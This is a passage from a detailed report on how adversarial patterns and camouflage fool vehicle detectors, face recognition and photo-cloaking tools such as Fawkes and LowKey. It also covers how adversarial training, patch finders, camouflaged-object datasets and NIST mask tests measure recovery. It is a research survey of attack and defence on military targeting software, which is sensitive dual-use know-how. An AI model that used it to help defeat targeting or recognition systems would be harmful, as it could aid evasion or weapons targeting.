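He then computed 24 patches against this detector, varying their size, colours and transparency. When he pasted them onto the vehicles, the detector's mean F1 fell from 0.55 to 0.38. He trained the patch finder on ten of the patches and tested it on all 24, where it had a mean F1 of 0.68.

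According to the abstract, the patches were on average 24% more detectable than the objects they were meant to hide. That matches the figures if the patches (0.68) are compared with bare vehicles (0.55). Compared with the patched vehicles (0.38), the patches were 79% more detectable.

The fourteen patches left out of the patch finder's training are its most important test, because an enemy will bring new ones. Averaging Van Etten's results gives an F1 of 0.75 for the ten patches used in training and 0.64 for the fourteen new ones. Two black-and-white patches, which scored 0.13 and 0.12, caused most of the difference. The other twelve new patches average 0.73.

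One of those two was also the most effective of all 24 at hiding vehicles, reducing the vehicle detector's F1 to 0.25. Van Etten suspects that the patch finder missed both because they looked so different from the patches it was trained on, a weakness it shared with the detector it was supposed to protect. Adding black-and-white patches to the training data would probably have fixed this, but he did not test it, and he asks how large a library of patches a defender would need.

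Only four of the 24 patches made vehicles harder to find than bare ones when the higher of the detector's and the patch finder's scores was used. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better from the detector but were easier for the patch finder to spot. A small, faint patch might therefore serve an attacker better than a large, opaque one, unless the defender has never seen the larger patch before.

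These patches existed only as digital overlays, and some were partly transparent, unlike ordinary paint. The patch finder also had an advantage because patches were common in the test. On a real road almost no vehicle would have a patch, so most alarms might come from things like buses covered in advertising.

Another defence finds the patch and blanks it out before the picture reaches the vehicle detector. That could work for a patch on a truck's roof. If the pattern covered the whole truck, blanking it out would remove the truck from the picture and leave a truck-shaped hole, so it would be better to report the hole as a possible truck.

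### Retraining against the worst pattern

Adversarial training changes the vehicle detector itself. Its simplest form is ordinary retraining on pictures of vehicles in the enemy's pattern. Zhang and colleagues did this with radar images in the corner-reflector experiment described earlier and recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, but only against a single known trick.

Yan and Yin give the more demanding form as a minimum of a maximum. Adapted to camouflage, it reads:

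best detector = arg min over *θ* of E[ max over *P* of *L*(*θ*, *P*) ]

The detector's parameters are *θ*, and *L* is its error on a vehicle painted with pattern *P*. The inner maximum finds the pattern that causes the largest error with the current parameters. The outer minimum adjusts the parameters to reduce that error, after which a different pattern may be the worst one. In practice, a program alternates between attacking the detector and training it, and every round of attack requires more computation.

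Yan and Yin's original formula takes the maximum over only small changes to the pixel values. An army can repaint every panel in any colour, so the detector must be prepared for a far larger range of patterns. The training program can search only part of that range, and the detector may remain weak against patterns the search never reached.

The first RAUCA paper recommends adversarial training with its own patterns as a remedy. But the detectors it tested had trained only on ordinary photographs, so the results show how vulnerable an unprepared detector is but not how much retraining would help. The Fraunhofer study also proposes using its patterns to harden detectors.

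The random-paint comparison suggests that part of the loss comes from unfamiliar paint, and developers should be able to recover that part by training on vehicles in many kinds of paint. The rest comes from fitting the pattern to particular weaknesses in the detector. Training can remove the weaknesses that one pattern uses, but the attacker can then look for others.

Retraining may also make a detector less accurate on ordinary images. A detector that must recognise a truck in any paint has to rely more on outline, wheels and shadow. Civilian trucks share those features, and telling one type of vehicle from another may require the surface details to which the retrained detector gives less weight. A report that gives only the recovery on patterned vehicles omits any such loss.

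Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. In randomised smoothing, which Yan and Yin also describe, the software adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, no change smaller than a certain size can alter the result.

The guarantee covers only changes far smaller than those camouflage makes. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, and 99% of the noisy copies give the winning answer while 1% give the runner-up. By the formula in the survey, the guarantee then covers changes up to a size of 0.58. If a vehicle fills a square of 34 by 34 pixels and repainting it changes every colour value by 0.3, the size of the change is about 18, some 30 times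 that limit.

### Why strong defences fail an adaptive test

Researchers often report a defence that seems to stop nearly every attack, only for someone else to break it soon afterwards. Usually the first team had tested it with attacks designed for an undefended model. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined. The defences had been published at leading machine-learning conferences, and nearly all were for image classifiers. The original teams had tried to test them against adaptive attacks, but their attempts were too weak.

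A defence can make a detector look robust by disrupting the attacker's calculation without improving the detector. Suppose the software rounds all colours to a few levels before looking for vehicles. Tiny changes in the pattern then make no difference to the score, so a program that relies on them cannot determine which changes to make, and it stops. The tester records the detector as robust. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation during the calculation, and the resulting pattern may work against the real software.

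Van Etten's patch finder could face another kind of adaptive attack. He designed his patches only to lower the vehicle detector's score, since the patch finder didn't exist yet. An attacker who knew about both programs would look for a pattern that scores low on both. The two black-and-white patches came close to this by accident, which suggests that a deliberate search might well succeed.

Developers of vision models now have standard sets of attacks to test against. Yan and Yin list AutoAttack, which runs several attacks in sequence without adjustment for each model. Such a set catches many weak defences and makes results comparable. But it is the same for every model, so a defence that passes may still fail against an attack designed specifically for it.

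An adaptive test is arguably harsher than war, because an enemy may not know that the detector has changed, let alone have a copy of the new one. If an army copied its patterns from published papers, a patch finder trained on those patterns could detect them. A defence that would fail against an expert with full knowledge of it might therefore be useful to an army for months. This argument is weaker for detectors carried on cheap drones, because the other side regularly collects the wreckage.

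Computing a new pattern would not slow an attacker much. Wise and Plested needed about 20 hours on one graphics processor for their final experiment, and Yan and colleagues also used a single processor. Obtaining the new detector, printing the pattern and repainting the vehicles would probably take much longer. These delays determine how long a retrained detector stays useful, and laboratory studies don't measure them.

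### A fair test of a retrained detector

Testing whether a retrained detector can recognize objects under computed camouflage requires new patterns designed against that detector. The developers would first fix its parameters and confidence threshold. A separate team would then receive a copy and compute the patterns, using a stated amount of time and computing power. The team should be separate because developers have little reason to look hard for ways to defeat their own detector.

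The invented results below show how much the choice of test matters. Both detectors use thresholds that produce the same number of false alarms on ordinary traffic.

| Trucks in the test (invented figures) | Recall of old detector | Recall of retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 85% | 82% |
| The pattern used for retraining | 30% | 80% |
| Other patterns computed against the old detector | 32% | 62% |
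| New pattern computed against the retrained detector | 55% | 41% |

Retraining raises recall from 30% to 80% on trucks painted with the pattern used in retraining, and this is the result a press release would quote. Some of the improvement extends to patterns the developers had not used (third row). When the enemy computes a new pattern against the retrained detector, the detector finds 41% of the trucks (last row). That is better than the 30% its predecessor found against a pattern computed for it, but only about half the 80% in the press release. Retraining also lowers recall on trucks in ordinary paint by three points (first row).

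The old detector does better than the new one in the last row because the attacker computed that pattern against the new one. A defender could run both detectors and investigate any truck that either one reports. This would produce more false alarms, and the next attacker could compute a pattern against both.

It takes several rounds to tell whether the detector is becoming harder to fool. In each round, the developers would retrain it on the latest pattern and give the new version to the attackers, whose budget would stay the same. If recall against each new pattern rises from 41% to, say, 50% and then 58%, the detector is improving against patterns it hasn't seen. If recall stays near 41%, the detector is only learning the patterns it was trained on.

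The final patterns also need a physical test, because the improved RAUCA pattern lost much of its effect when printed. Ideally, the test would use full-sized, unwashed vehicles, filmed on several days from the height at which the drones fly. It should also include buses with advertisements and brightly wrapped delivery vans on the same roads, since a detector trained to flag unusual paint will encounter far more of these than disguised trucks.

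## Detectors trained to find objects that blend into their background

Retraining a detector against a disguise can start only after somebody has noticed the disguise. Researchers in camouflaged object detection instead train their models on hidden objects from the start, so that the models learn the small signs that give them away. Most of the training pictures show animals. If what a model learned from a moth on bark also helped it find a tank under a net, an army could have a detector ready before the enemy's next camouflage appeared.

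Unlike the detectors described so far, these models mark every pixel that belongs to a hidden object, which gives an outline instead of a box. They also usually don't name the object, so a person or a second program has to decide whether it is a deer or a howitzer.

### COD10K and SINet

The field had few images to work with at first. CHAMELEON (2018) has 76, and CAMO (2019) has 1,250 images of camouflaged objects. *Concealed Object Detection* (Fan, Ji and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger collection called COD10K and a model called SINet. The same group presented the first versions of both in 2020.

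COD10K has 10,000 images, of which 5,066 contain a hidden object. Most of these came from Flickr searches such as "concealed animal", "hidden wolf spider" and "dead-leaf mantis". The hidden objects fall into 69 categories, nearly all of them animals. The remaining 4,934 images show conspicuous objects or plain scenery.

Annotators gave each hidden object a category and a box, noted difficulties such as blurred boundaries, and traced its outline. Tracing took about an hour per image. At that rate, outlining 1,000 pictures of a new camouflage net would take 25 people a working week, so this kind of labelling doesn't suit a seven-day retraining goal like Desert Sentry's.

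SINet works in two stages, modeled on how animals hunt. In the search stage of the 2021 version, the network examines the texture around each point at several widths and produces a rough map of where something may be hidden. In the identification stage, it inverts the map to suppress the area already marked and searches the rest for missed parts of the object, such as its edges. It adds these parts to the map and repeats the process at finer levels of detail.

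When Fan and colleagues removed the inversion and retrained the network, its main score on COD10K fell only from 0.815 to 0.814. But training on hidden objects isn't enough by itself. Mask R-CNN, a widely used general-purpose program, scored only 0.613 after training on the same pictures.

### What the scores measure

Researchers compare the outline that a model draws with the one that a person traced, and they usually report four scores.

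Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference per pixel between the model's map and the human outline, on a scale where 0 is perfect. It is a poor guide when objects are small, because a model that marks nothing can still get an almost perfect score. Hidden objects cover 8.94% of a COD10K image on average, so a model that marked nothing would have an MAE of about 0.09. If a vehicle covered 0.02% of a drone picture, the same model would have an MAE of 0.0002.

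The S-measure, the main score in this field, runs from 0 to 1 and compares the structure of the predicted shape with that of the object's true shape. The E-measure combines the match at each pixel with statistics for the whole image. The weighted F-measure combines precision and recall, counted over pixels instead of objects, and weights errors by their location.

All four rate the quality of a drawing. An S-measure of 0.90 does not mean that the model found 90% of the hidden animals.

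### Progress on the same 2,026 images

Researchers still use the COD10K test set, which has 2,026 images with hidden objects. *LAD-COD* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a new model with fourteen earlier ones on these images. Most of the scores in the table below come from that paper.

| Model | Year | S-measure (higher is better) | MAE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINet | 2020 | 0.776 | 0.043 |
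| ZoomNet | 2022 | 0.838 | 0.029 |
| SAM-Adapter | 2023 | 0.883 | 0.025 |
| CamoFormer | 2024 | 0.869 | 0.023 |
| MM-SAM | 2025 | 0.896 | 0.023 |
| LAD-COD | 2026 | 0.898 | 0.017 |
| SAM without adaptation | 2023 | 0.730 | 0.093 |
| GPT-4V combined with SAM | 2023 | 0.601 | 0.187 |

Fan and colleagues give slightly worse figures for the 2020 SINet (0.771 and 0.051), so small differences in the table mean little.

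Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines objects in ordinary photographs. Without adaptation, it does badly on camouflaged objects, according to *CamoNAS* (2026), and its mean absolute error (MAE) is no better than that of a blank mask. *CFCamo* (2026) reports even worse scores for SAM combined with GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images. GPT-4V is now three years old, so this result is weak evidence about current general-purpose systems.

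Adapting SAM to camouflage helps a great deal, as the scores of SAM-Adapter and MM-SAM show. LAD-COD combines SAM with a language model. The user supplies a picture and the instruction "Please segment the camouflaged object in this image", and the language model turns both into a numerical description of the target. This description guides the part of SAM that draws the outline and helps select relevant features from the picture. A separate network trained on camouflage preserves the faint edges and textures.

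The S-measure has risen by only 0.015 since 2023, although MAE has kept falling. Some of the progress may be specific to these images, because researchers have been comparing designs on them for six years.

The photographs are also clearer than much of what a drone records. *COD10K-C* (2026) adds blur, noise and other damage to the same test images. It measures accuracy with the Dice score, which is 1 when the predicted and true outlines coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. A model that scores 0.73 on the clean images may fall to 0.55 under moderate motion blur.

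### Soldiers and vehicles

The usual training set combines 3,040 images from COD10K with 1,000 from CAMO. Most of the images show animals. Some show people, since CAMO, according to *Depth Awakens* (2024), covers body painting and military camouflage. *Camouflaged Object Detection with Feature Grafting and Distractor Aware* (2023) therefore exaggerates when it says that existing methods train only on natural camouflage.

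That paper introduced ACOD2K, a set of 2,000 images collected mostly through searches for terms like "military camouflage" and "Ghillie suit". *A Survey of Camouflaged Object Detection and Beyond* (2024) lists MHCD2022, a military set of 3,000 images. Both sets are small given the variety of uniforms, nets, vehicles and landscapes that military camouflage involves.

*Research on Camouflaged Human Target Detection Based on Deep Learning* uses 1,000 pictures of camouflaged soldiers, all taken from about 60 internet videos, so many of the pictures probably show the same scene.

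For *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) photographed vehicles from a drone, which is much closer to military use. Their 3,726 samples show tanks, missile vehicles and jeeps that cover 0.014% to 0.031% of the image. The average hidden object in COD10K covers a share at least 290 times as large. In the polarisation camera's pictures, each vehicle would fill a square about 26 to 39 pixels wide.

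The drone carried three kinds of camera for detection. One recorded heat. Another recorded 25 narrow bands of red and near-infrared light, in which paint and leaves of the same green can look different. The third measured polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate. This direction changes when light reflects off smooth man-made surfaces.

A separate detector searched each camera's pictures, drew boxes around the vehicles it found, and named their type. The system accepted a target if at least two detectors agreed on it, or if one detector gave it a confidence score above 0.75.

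| Camera | Recall | Precision | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisation | 62% | 92% | 77% |
| Red and near-infrared bands | 59% | 92% | 76% |
| Heat | 52% | 87% | 73% |
| All three combined | 70% | 90% | 83% |

The combined cameras found more vehicles than any single camera but still missed 30% of them. Combining them helped because they made different errors. The heat camera missed a metal tank because bare metal gives off little infrared radiation, and the narrow-band detector mistook woodland textures for plastic vehicles.

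This dataset is also relevant to the decoy problem because Wang and colleagues treat metal and plastic tanks as separate classes, and do the same for missile vehicles. Detectors must distinguish the materials to achieve a high mAP, which is roughly what an army needs to reject a plastic dummy. But Wang and colleagues designed the experiment to test camouflage, and the metal vehicles may also have been mock-ups.

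Other groups have collected images in additional wavelengths. *HyperCOD* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides 350 images with detailed spectral information, which is very few for training a network. *MCOD* (2025) reports that models do significantly better with several wavelength bands than with ordinary colour pictures, and *Seeing the Unseen* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) also argues for the extra bands.

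### New terrain

The spectral band that best exposes a target depends on the surroundings. Hupel and Stütz (2023), in *Measuring and Predicting Sensor Performance for Camouflage Detection in Multispectral Imagery*, made 853 multispectral captures of camouflaged targets in different environments. They trained software to predict from an ordinary picture of the scene which band would show a target best, so that a small drone could choose its sensor. Warm surroundings can hide a person's body heat from heat cameras once the air is above 30 °C, according to *UAV multispectral multi-domain feature optimization for the air-to-ground recognition*, a study of drone searches for injured people.

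A model trained in one landscape could therefore do much worse in another. Wang and colleagues photographed woodland, grassland and built-up areas. They took their training and test images from the same collection, so their scores don't show how the system would do in a desert.

Fan and colleagues tested a detector across datasets, which is a rough substitute for testing it across terrains. They trained the 2020 SINet on 800 images from either CAMO or COD10K and tested it on 200 images from each. The model trained on CAMO had an S-measure of 0.803 on CAMO and 0.702 on COD10K, a drop of 12.6%.

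Most of that drop seems to come from harder test pictures. The model trained on COD10K scored only 0.700 on COD10K, so training on CAMO instead did not lower the score there. On the CAMO test, however, the model trained on COD10K scored 0.742, about 8% lower than the 0.803 scored by the model trained on CAMO. Both collections consist of photographs from the internet, so scores could fall much further when a model trained on either one is used on drone video.

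### Scenes with nothing hidden in them

A patrol drone mostly films ground where nobody is hiding, but the standard test contains no such images. *Modality-Specific Hierarchical Enhancement for RGB-D Camouflaged Object Detection* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers test on the 2,026 COD10K images with hidden objects and leave out the rest. A model can do well on this test without learning to return an empty result when nothing is hidden. LAD-COD's instruction to segment "the camouflaged object" even implies that there is one.

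*Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested three published models on 1,000 pictures of empty scenery and 2,000 of objects in plain view. CamoDiffusion and RUN each falsely detected a camouflaged object in 95% of the empty scenes, and both flagged every plainly visible object as camouflaged. USCNet, which was designed to allow for pictures without camouflage, falsely detected a camouflaged object in 20% of the empty scenes.

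Chen and colleagues then built OPC16K, a collection of 16,245 images, 7,245 of which contain no camouflaged object. They matched the kinds of animals across the groups, because a model could otherwise learn that spiders are always camouflaged and sheep never are. They retrained the earlier models on this collection and added their own, OPCNet, which first predicts whether the picture contains any object and then whether that object is camouflaged.

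| Model after training on OPC16K | False alarms on empty scenes | False alarms on visible objects | Camouflaged images recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUN | 7.6% | 21.8% | 89.2% |
| CamoDiffusion | 8.4% | 18.2% | 90.9% |
| USCNet | 17.9% | 32.1% | 90.5% |
| VSCode | 7.4% | 9.3% | 85.6% |
| OPCNet | 5.0% | 18.1% | 93.0% |

RUN's false-alarm rate on empty scenes fell from 95% to under 8%, so most of the problem came from the training pictures and is fairly easy to reduce. In Chen and colleagues' own results, VSCode had a lower false-alarm rate than OPCNet on visible objects, although they claim that OPCNet had the lowest rate on both kinds of picture. But VSCode recognised fewer of the camouflaged images.

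A false alarm on a visible object may not matter much to an army, because software that reports a truck in plain view as camouflaged has still found a truck. False alarms on empty scenes matter more, and even OPCNet's 5% is too high for a wide search. Suppose a drone takes 10,000 pictures and 10 of them show a hidden vehicle. At OPCNet's rates, the software would recognise about 9 of the 10 and raise about 500 false alarms, so its precision would be under 2%.

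*CFCamo* tests models on pairs of pictures, each consisting of an original and a copy from which software has removed the hidden object. A model has to find the object in the original and report nothing in the copy. Since the background is the same in both, the model can't pass by recognising typical hiding places, though it might learn to spot traces of the editing.

### Does the training carry over to unseen camouflage?

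The Dutch experiment in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* gives the most direct evidence on military vehicles. The researchers trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles. Its mean average precision (mAP) was 86.6% on other uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8% on camouflaged ones.

They then used an image generator to add imitation foliage, netting and multispectral covers (designed to work against heat sensors and other instruments as well as the eye) to the training pictures. This training raised the detector's mAP on real camouflaged vehicles to 69.9%, recovering a little under half of the lost accuracy. Its performance on vehicles without camouflage did not drop.

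This gain came from preparing for kinds of camouflage that the researchers already knew about. A second version of the training is better evidence of how a detector would handle unknown kinds. The researchers replaced the imitation camouflage with plain black bars across the vehicles, a pattern unlike any army's camouflage. The detector's mAP on camouflaged vehicles rose to 62.6%, so training with partly hidden vehicles recovered about 6 of the 30 points lost.

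Neither method helped with multispectral covers. The detector's mAP on those was 75.4% with no special training, 71.2% after training with bars and 70.9% after training with the generator's imitations, which looked wrong. The results varied by several points between training runs and were based on 69 pictures, so the decline may be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted the generator using 14 real examples, mAP reached 76.5%. Doubling the share of imitations in the training data raised it to 79.8% but lowered the score for camouflage overall from 67.5% to 64.9%.

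Training on hidden objects therefore seems to carry over in part to new disguises that hide a vehicle in familiar ways, by covering parts of it or matching its surroundings. The 303 test pictures were mostly close-ups, so the size of the benefit for a drone is unknown.

There is much less reason to expect these detectors to help against disguises that don't rely on blending in. A truck with black and white stripes doesn't blend into its background, and a model trained on OPC16K would be right to classify it as an object in plain view. Inflatable tanks are also meant to be seen. A pattern computed to fool one of these models might succeed, as such patterns do against other networks, but the standard COD10K test doesn't include any.

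## Face recognition after masks and altered photographs

Face recognition, unlike the military cases, has dated measurements of software in use before and after it adapted to a disguise. They exist because people in many countries suddenly began wearing masks in early 2020, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, was already testing the software that had to recognise them. NIST lets developers submit face-recognition algorithms whenever they are ready and runs them all on the same photographs.

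### How NIST tested the masks

In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) tested 89 algorithms submitted by mid-March 2020, before the developers expected NIST to test them on masked faces. Each algorithm had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, as an automatic passport gate does. One was a portrait from an application for immigration benefits, and the other was a webcam picture of a traveller entering the United States.

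The researchers drew masks onto the border pictures rather than collect photographs of people in real masks. Free software located the features of each face, and the researchers used those points to place a solid shape over the nose and mouth. They varied the shape's colour, its width and how far it reached up the nose. The whole test used 6.2 million images of a million people.

The test measured how often each algorithm failed to match a person with their own portrait, at thresholds that let through no more than one impostor in 100,000. The most accurate algorithms failed for about 0.3% of bare faces and about 5% of faces with a mask that reached almost to the eyes and covered about 70% of the face. Some algorithms that missed fewer than 1% of bare faces missed between 20% and 50% of masked ones.

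The algorithms made more errors the higher the mask sat on the face. Compared with bare faces, the median algorithm made about 10 times as many errors when the mask left the nose uncovered, 25 times as many when it was in the usual position and 36 times as many when it was at its highest. Wide masks caused roughly twice as many errors as rounder ones. Most algorithms also did worse with black masks than with light blue ones, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

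### Catching up within the year

*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), published on 30 November, added 65 algorithms that developers had submitted since mid-March to its evaluation, for a total of 152. Some developers had cut their error rates on masked faces by up to a factor of ten. A chart in the slides for an October conference talk, *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), shows an error rate falling from 43% before March to 5% in July.

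Such a large recovery by July was not typical. The median error rate on masked faces was only about 25% lower among the newer algorithms than among the older ones. Some of the newer ones still failed on 10% to 40% of masked faces, although they missed fewer than 1% of unmasked faces.

The best results hardly changed in 2020. One algorithm from before the pandemic had an error rate of 2.4% with a mask in the usual position, up from 0.4% without one. In November, Ngan and colleagues gave 2.4% to 5% as the range for the best cases. Much of that year's progress therefore came from weaker algorithms catching up with a few that had been fairly accurate on masked faces from the start.

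NIST tests algorithms as black boxes and didn't know which ones their developers had designed for masks. Ngan and colleagues inferred from the scores that some had adapted. With a mask in the usual position, the median algorithm's errors fell from 25 to 20 times its errors on bare faces, so general progress in face recognition probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. But the earlier and later algorithms may also have come from different mixes of companies.

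Some developers may have trained their algorithms on pictures with masks drawn on, much like NIST's test pictures. Those algorithms might do less well on real masks made of crumpled cloth.

The most recent figures come from Neurotechnology, a vendor of face-recognition software, whose *FRTE Face Masks Effects* summarises NIST's results as of 20 December 2023, after 263 submissions. The company reports that its own algorithm came third on masked faces, with an error rate of 0.75%.

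| Results | Best error rate, bare faces | Best error rate, masked faces | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020, older algorithms, highest mask | 0.3% | about 5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| November 2020, all algorithms | 0.3–0.5% | 2.4–5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| December 2023, as reported by Neurotechnology | 0.13% | 0.60% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others. If Neurotechnology gives the threshold correctly, the 2023 test was stricter about impostors, which makes the improvement look smaller than it was. But the company doesn't say how high on the face the masks reached. Masks still raised the best error rate more than fourfold. The page for NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, last updated in March 2025, lists no mask report after November 2020, though it may be out of date.

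Even after the recovery, most algorithms accepted between 10 and 100 times as many impostors at the same threshold when both photographs showed masked faces, a problem these figures don't show. A rate of one impostor accepted in 100,000 rose to between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Two strangers in similar masks presumably look more alike to the software than two bare-faced strangers do. Algorithms from two developers, Idemia and Pensees, avoided the problem. Ngan and colleagues outline a possible design in which the software first checks for a mask and, if it finds one, compares only the region around the eyes.

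### Photographs altered to mislead a recogniser

Unlike surgical masks, the programs Fawkes and LowKey were designed to defeat face recognition software. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and had 500,000 downloads by April 2021. LowKey followed in January 2021. Both make small changes to a person's photographs before the person posts them online, so companies that collect pictures from the web for face recognition will collect the altered ones. The person hopes that the system will later fail to recognise them in an unaltered picture, such as one from a security camera.

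A face recognition system uses a neural network that has learned to turn pictures of faces into long lists of numbers, with similar lists for pictures of the same person. The system stores the lists for all the pictures it has collected. When a new picture arrives, it computes that picture's list and returns the name attached to the closest stored one. Fawkes and LowKey change the pixels in a person's photographs so that the stored lists are far from those that unaltered photographs would produce. The closest match to the security-camera picture is then somebody else.

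Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested both programs on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. They altered all the "online" pictures of one celebrity, left everyone else's alone, and asked the system to identify that celebrity in unaltered pictures. They repeated this with 20 different people. The programs worked well against an ordinary recogniser, which misidentified the protected person 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people. When the researchers instead trained a simple classifier on the collected pictures and left the underlying network fixed, the error rate was at least 93%.

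The researchers then acted as the company. Because anyone can use Fawkes and LowKey, they ran pictures of 265 other people through the programs and trained the network to give the altered and unaltered pictures of each person the same name. The extra training took only 500 steps, with 32 pictures per step, though they started with a network that Fawkes's developers had already hardened. Afterwards, the system made no more errors on people who had altered their pictures than on the average person. It also performed well on a second collection of celebrity pictures that was not used in the training.

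This was easier than the adversarial training described earlier, in which the attack changes with each update, because the alterations stayed the same while the network learned to handle them.

The researchers also trained software to spot altered pictures, and it found 99.8% of them with almost no false alarms. A company could use it to throw out the altered pictures and keep the rest. Detection was less reliable for pictures altered by a program that wasn't in the training data. Software trained only on LowKey pictures found 44% of the Fawkes ones, although software trained only on Fawkes pictures found 99.8% of the LowKey ones.

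### Waiting for a better model

A company that has never heard of Fawkes might defeat it by upgrading its software. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues searched the altered pictures with several other networks that had not trained on such pictures. The first version of Fawkes substantially raised the error rate of only one network, the one its developers had designed it against. The April 2021 update caused a 100% error rate on its new target and worked against several older networks, but failed against a newer one called MagFace.

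LowKey did better and fooled MagFace too. It mostly failed against CLIP, an OpenAI image model that the researchers had adapted for face recognition, though the adapted model still misidentified LowKey users 16% of the time, about twice its usual error rate.

The release dates don't support the idea of waiting for newer networks as well as the researchers suggest. MagFace appeared in March 2021, a month before the updated Fawkes, which failed against it, and two months after LowKey, which still worked. OpenAI released CLIP in January 2021, the same month as LowKey. These tests show that switching to a different network can undo the protection, but they are weaker evidence that networks released later will do so.

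A second experiment gives better evidence on that, though it used pictures of ordinary objects instead of faces. The researchers computed alterations to fool four networks that were among the best in 2015. The alterations reduced those networks' accuracy to zero, even when each network had five guesses per picture. The researchers then showed the same altered pictures to later networks. The table gives some of the results when only the first guess counts.

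| Network | Date | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| Dual Path Networks-107 | July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82% | 26% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The alterations became much less effective over five years, although the 2019 network in the table did worse than the one from 2018. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call them "near-ineffective" against later networks, which is too strong for this measure, since even the best network lost 26 points. The same network lost 11 points when it was allowed five guesses.

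### Who moves last

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue from these results that timing favours the company running the face recognition. Once a person posts an altered photograph and the company copies it, the person can't change that copy, but the company can replace its software as often as it likes. The alteration has to work against every network the company might try for as long as the face stays recognisable, because the company needs only one that can identify the person.

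If there is a one-in-five chance each year (an invented figure) that somebody releases a network that defeats a particular alteration, the chance that the photograph still protects its owner after ten years is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Ten years is a reasonable period because software trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30.

Switching to a better program doesn't restore the protection. The new version of Fawkes had fooled one network every time. When the researchers altered half of a person's pictures with the old version and half with the new one, that network was wrong only 6% of the time, because it could match the person through the half altered with the old version. A single unaltered picture also weakened the protection considerably. Most people had plenty of those online before Fawkes existed, so a company could even ignore everything posted since July 2020.

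The person also can't check whether the alterations work, because the company keeps its system private, while the company can download Fawkes and test against it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore expect no arms race, and they think people who want to avoid recognition have to rely on legislation. A law that made companies delete the pictures would remove the advantage of moving last, since companies would have no pictures left to search again.

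The researchers acknowledge that their experiments had limits. They used tidy collections of celebrity pictures and protected only one person at a time, which may have made recognition easier. The experiments are also five years old, and newer photo-altering programs might protect people for longer. But the timing argument would still apply unless the alterations worked against networks that nobody had yet built.

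### A truck can be repainted, but its old pictures can't

The order of moves is different for a vehicle on a road, because the detector on a drone is fixed when the drone takes off, and a crew may have repainted its truck that morning. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues write that the person hiding has the advantage when they can change their appearance in front of the camera, because the software's owner has to commit to a defence first.

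The crew can't repaint the truck in video that the drone has already recorded, though. Once the analysts have a better detector, they can run it on that video and find trucks that the old one missed. The side with the detector therefore adapts last, as it does with photographs stored on a company's server.

An old picture of a face is usually much more useful than an old picture of a truck, because a face identifies the same person for decades and a truck may leave within the hour. Haun found that over Kosovo, intelligence more than six hours old rarely led to a successful strike. In the earlier hypothetical case, the detector is ready 17 days after the new paint pattern appears, and the trucks in the old video will have left long before then.

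But the video may also show that forty of those trucks turned off the road at the same quarry, and the quarry will still be there. A second search is most useful for finding fixed sites, such as depots, workshops and airfields. It could also expose a decoy, if the old pictures show that a "launcher" hasn't moved or had a visitor in three weeks.

Analysts could also search old video to find out when a disguise first appeared and how many painted vehicles the old detector missed. Nobody has published such a count for the striped trucks. The search only works if someone has kept the video and the vehicles are visible in it, so it would not find a truck that was inside a shed.

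In a closer military equivalent of Fawkes, an army would try to corrupt what the enemy's detector learns. If it kept stripes on its trucks for long enough, a carelessly retrained detector might come to rely on the stripes and later miss plain trucks. The enemy's older pictures would largely prevent this if the developers kept them in the training data, just as unaltered photographs spoil the effect of Fawkes.

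### Why targeting software may recover more slowly

Masks were an unusually easy disguise for face recognition developers to deal with, because they could draw a mask on any portrait they already had and the name on the portrait would still be correct. NIST's test alone used 6.2 million images, whereas Wang and colleagues had 3,726 samples for their experiment with camouflaged vehicles. Developers can also draw camouflage on pictures of trucks, but someone first has to know what the new pattern looks like from several sides.

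The people in NIST's pictures were also cooperative. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Ngan said that most of them looked straight into the camera, and that people walking towards a door or caught in surveillance footage could be harder to recognise. The software only had to compare two pictures, each showing one face, whereas a drone's detector has to search a whole landscape, without anyone's cooperation, for an object that may cover a few dozen pixels.

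Discovering that the other side has changed something may be the slowest step in war, but developers already knew that people were wearing masks. Even so, the improvement from 43% to 5% took until July, far longer than the seven days Central Command wanted for a new detector. The comparison is rough because developers chose when to submit their algorithms and may have finished them earlier. The version from before March may also have been old by then, in which case some of the improvement was unrelated to masks.

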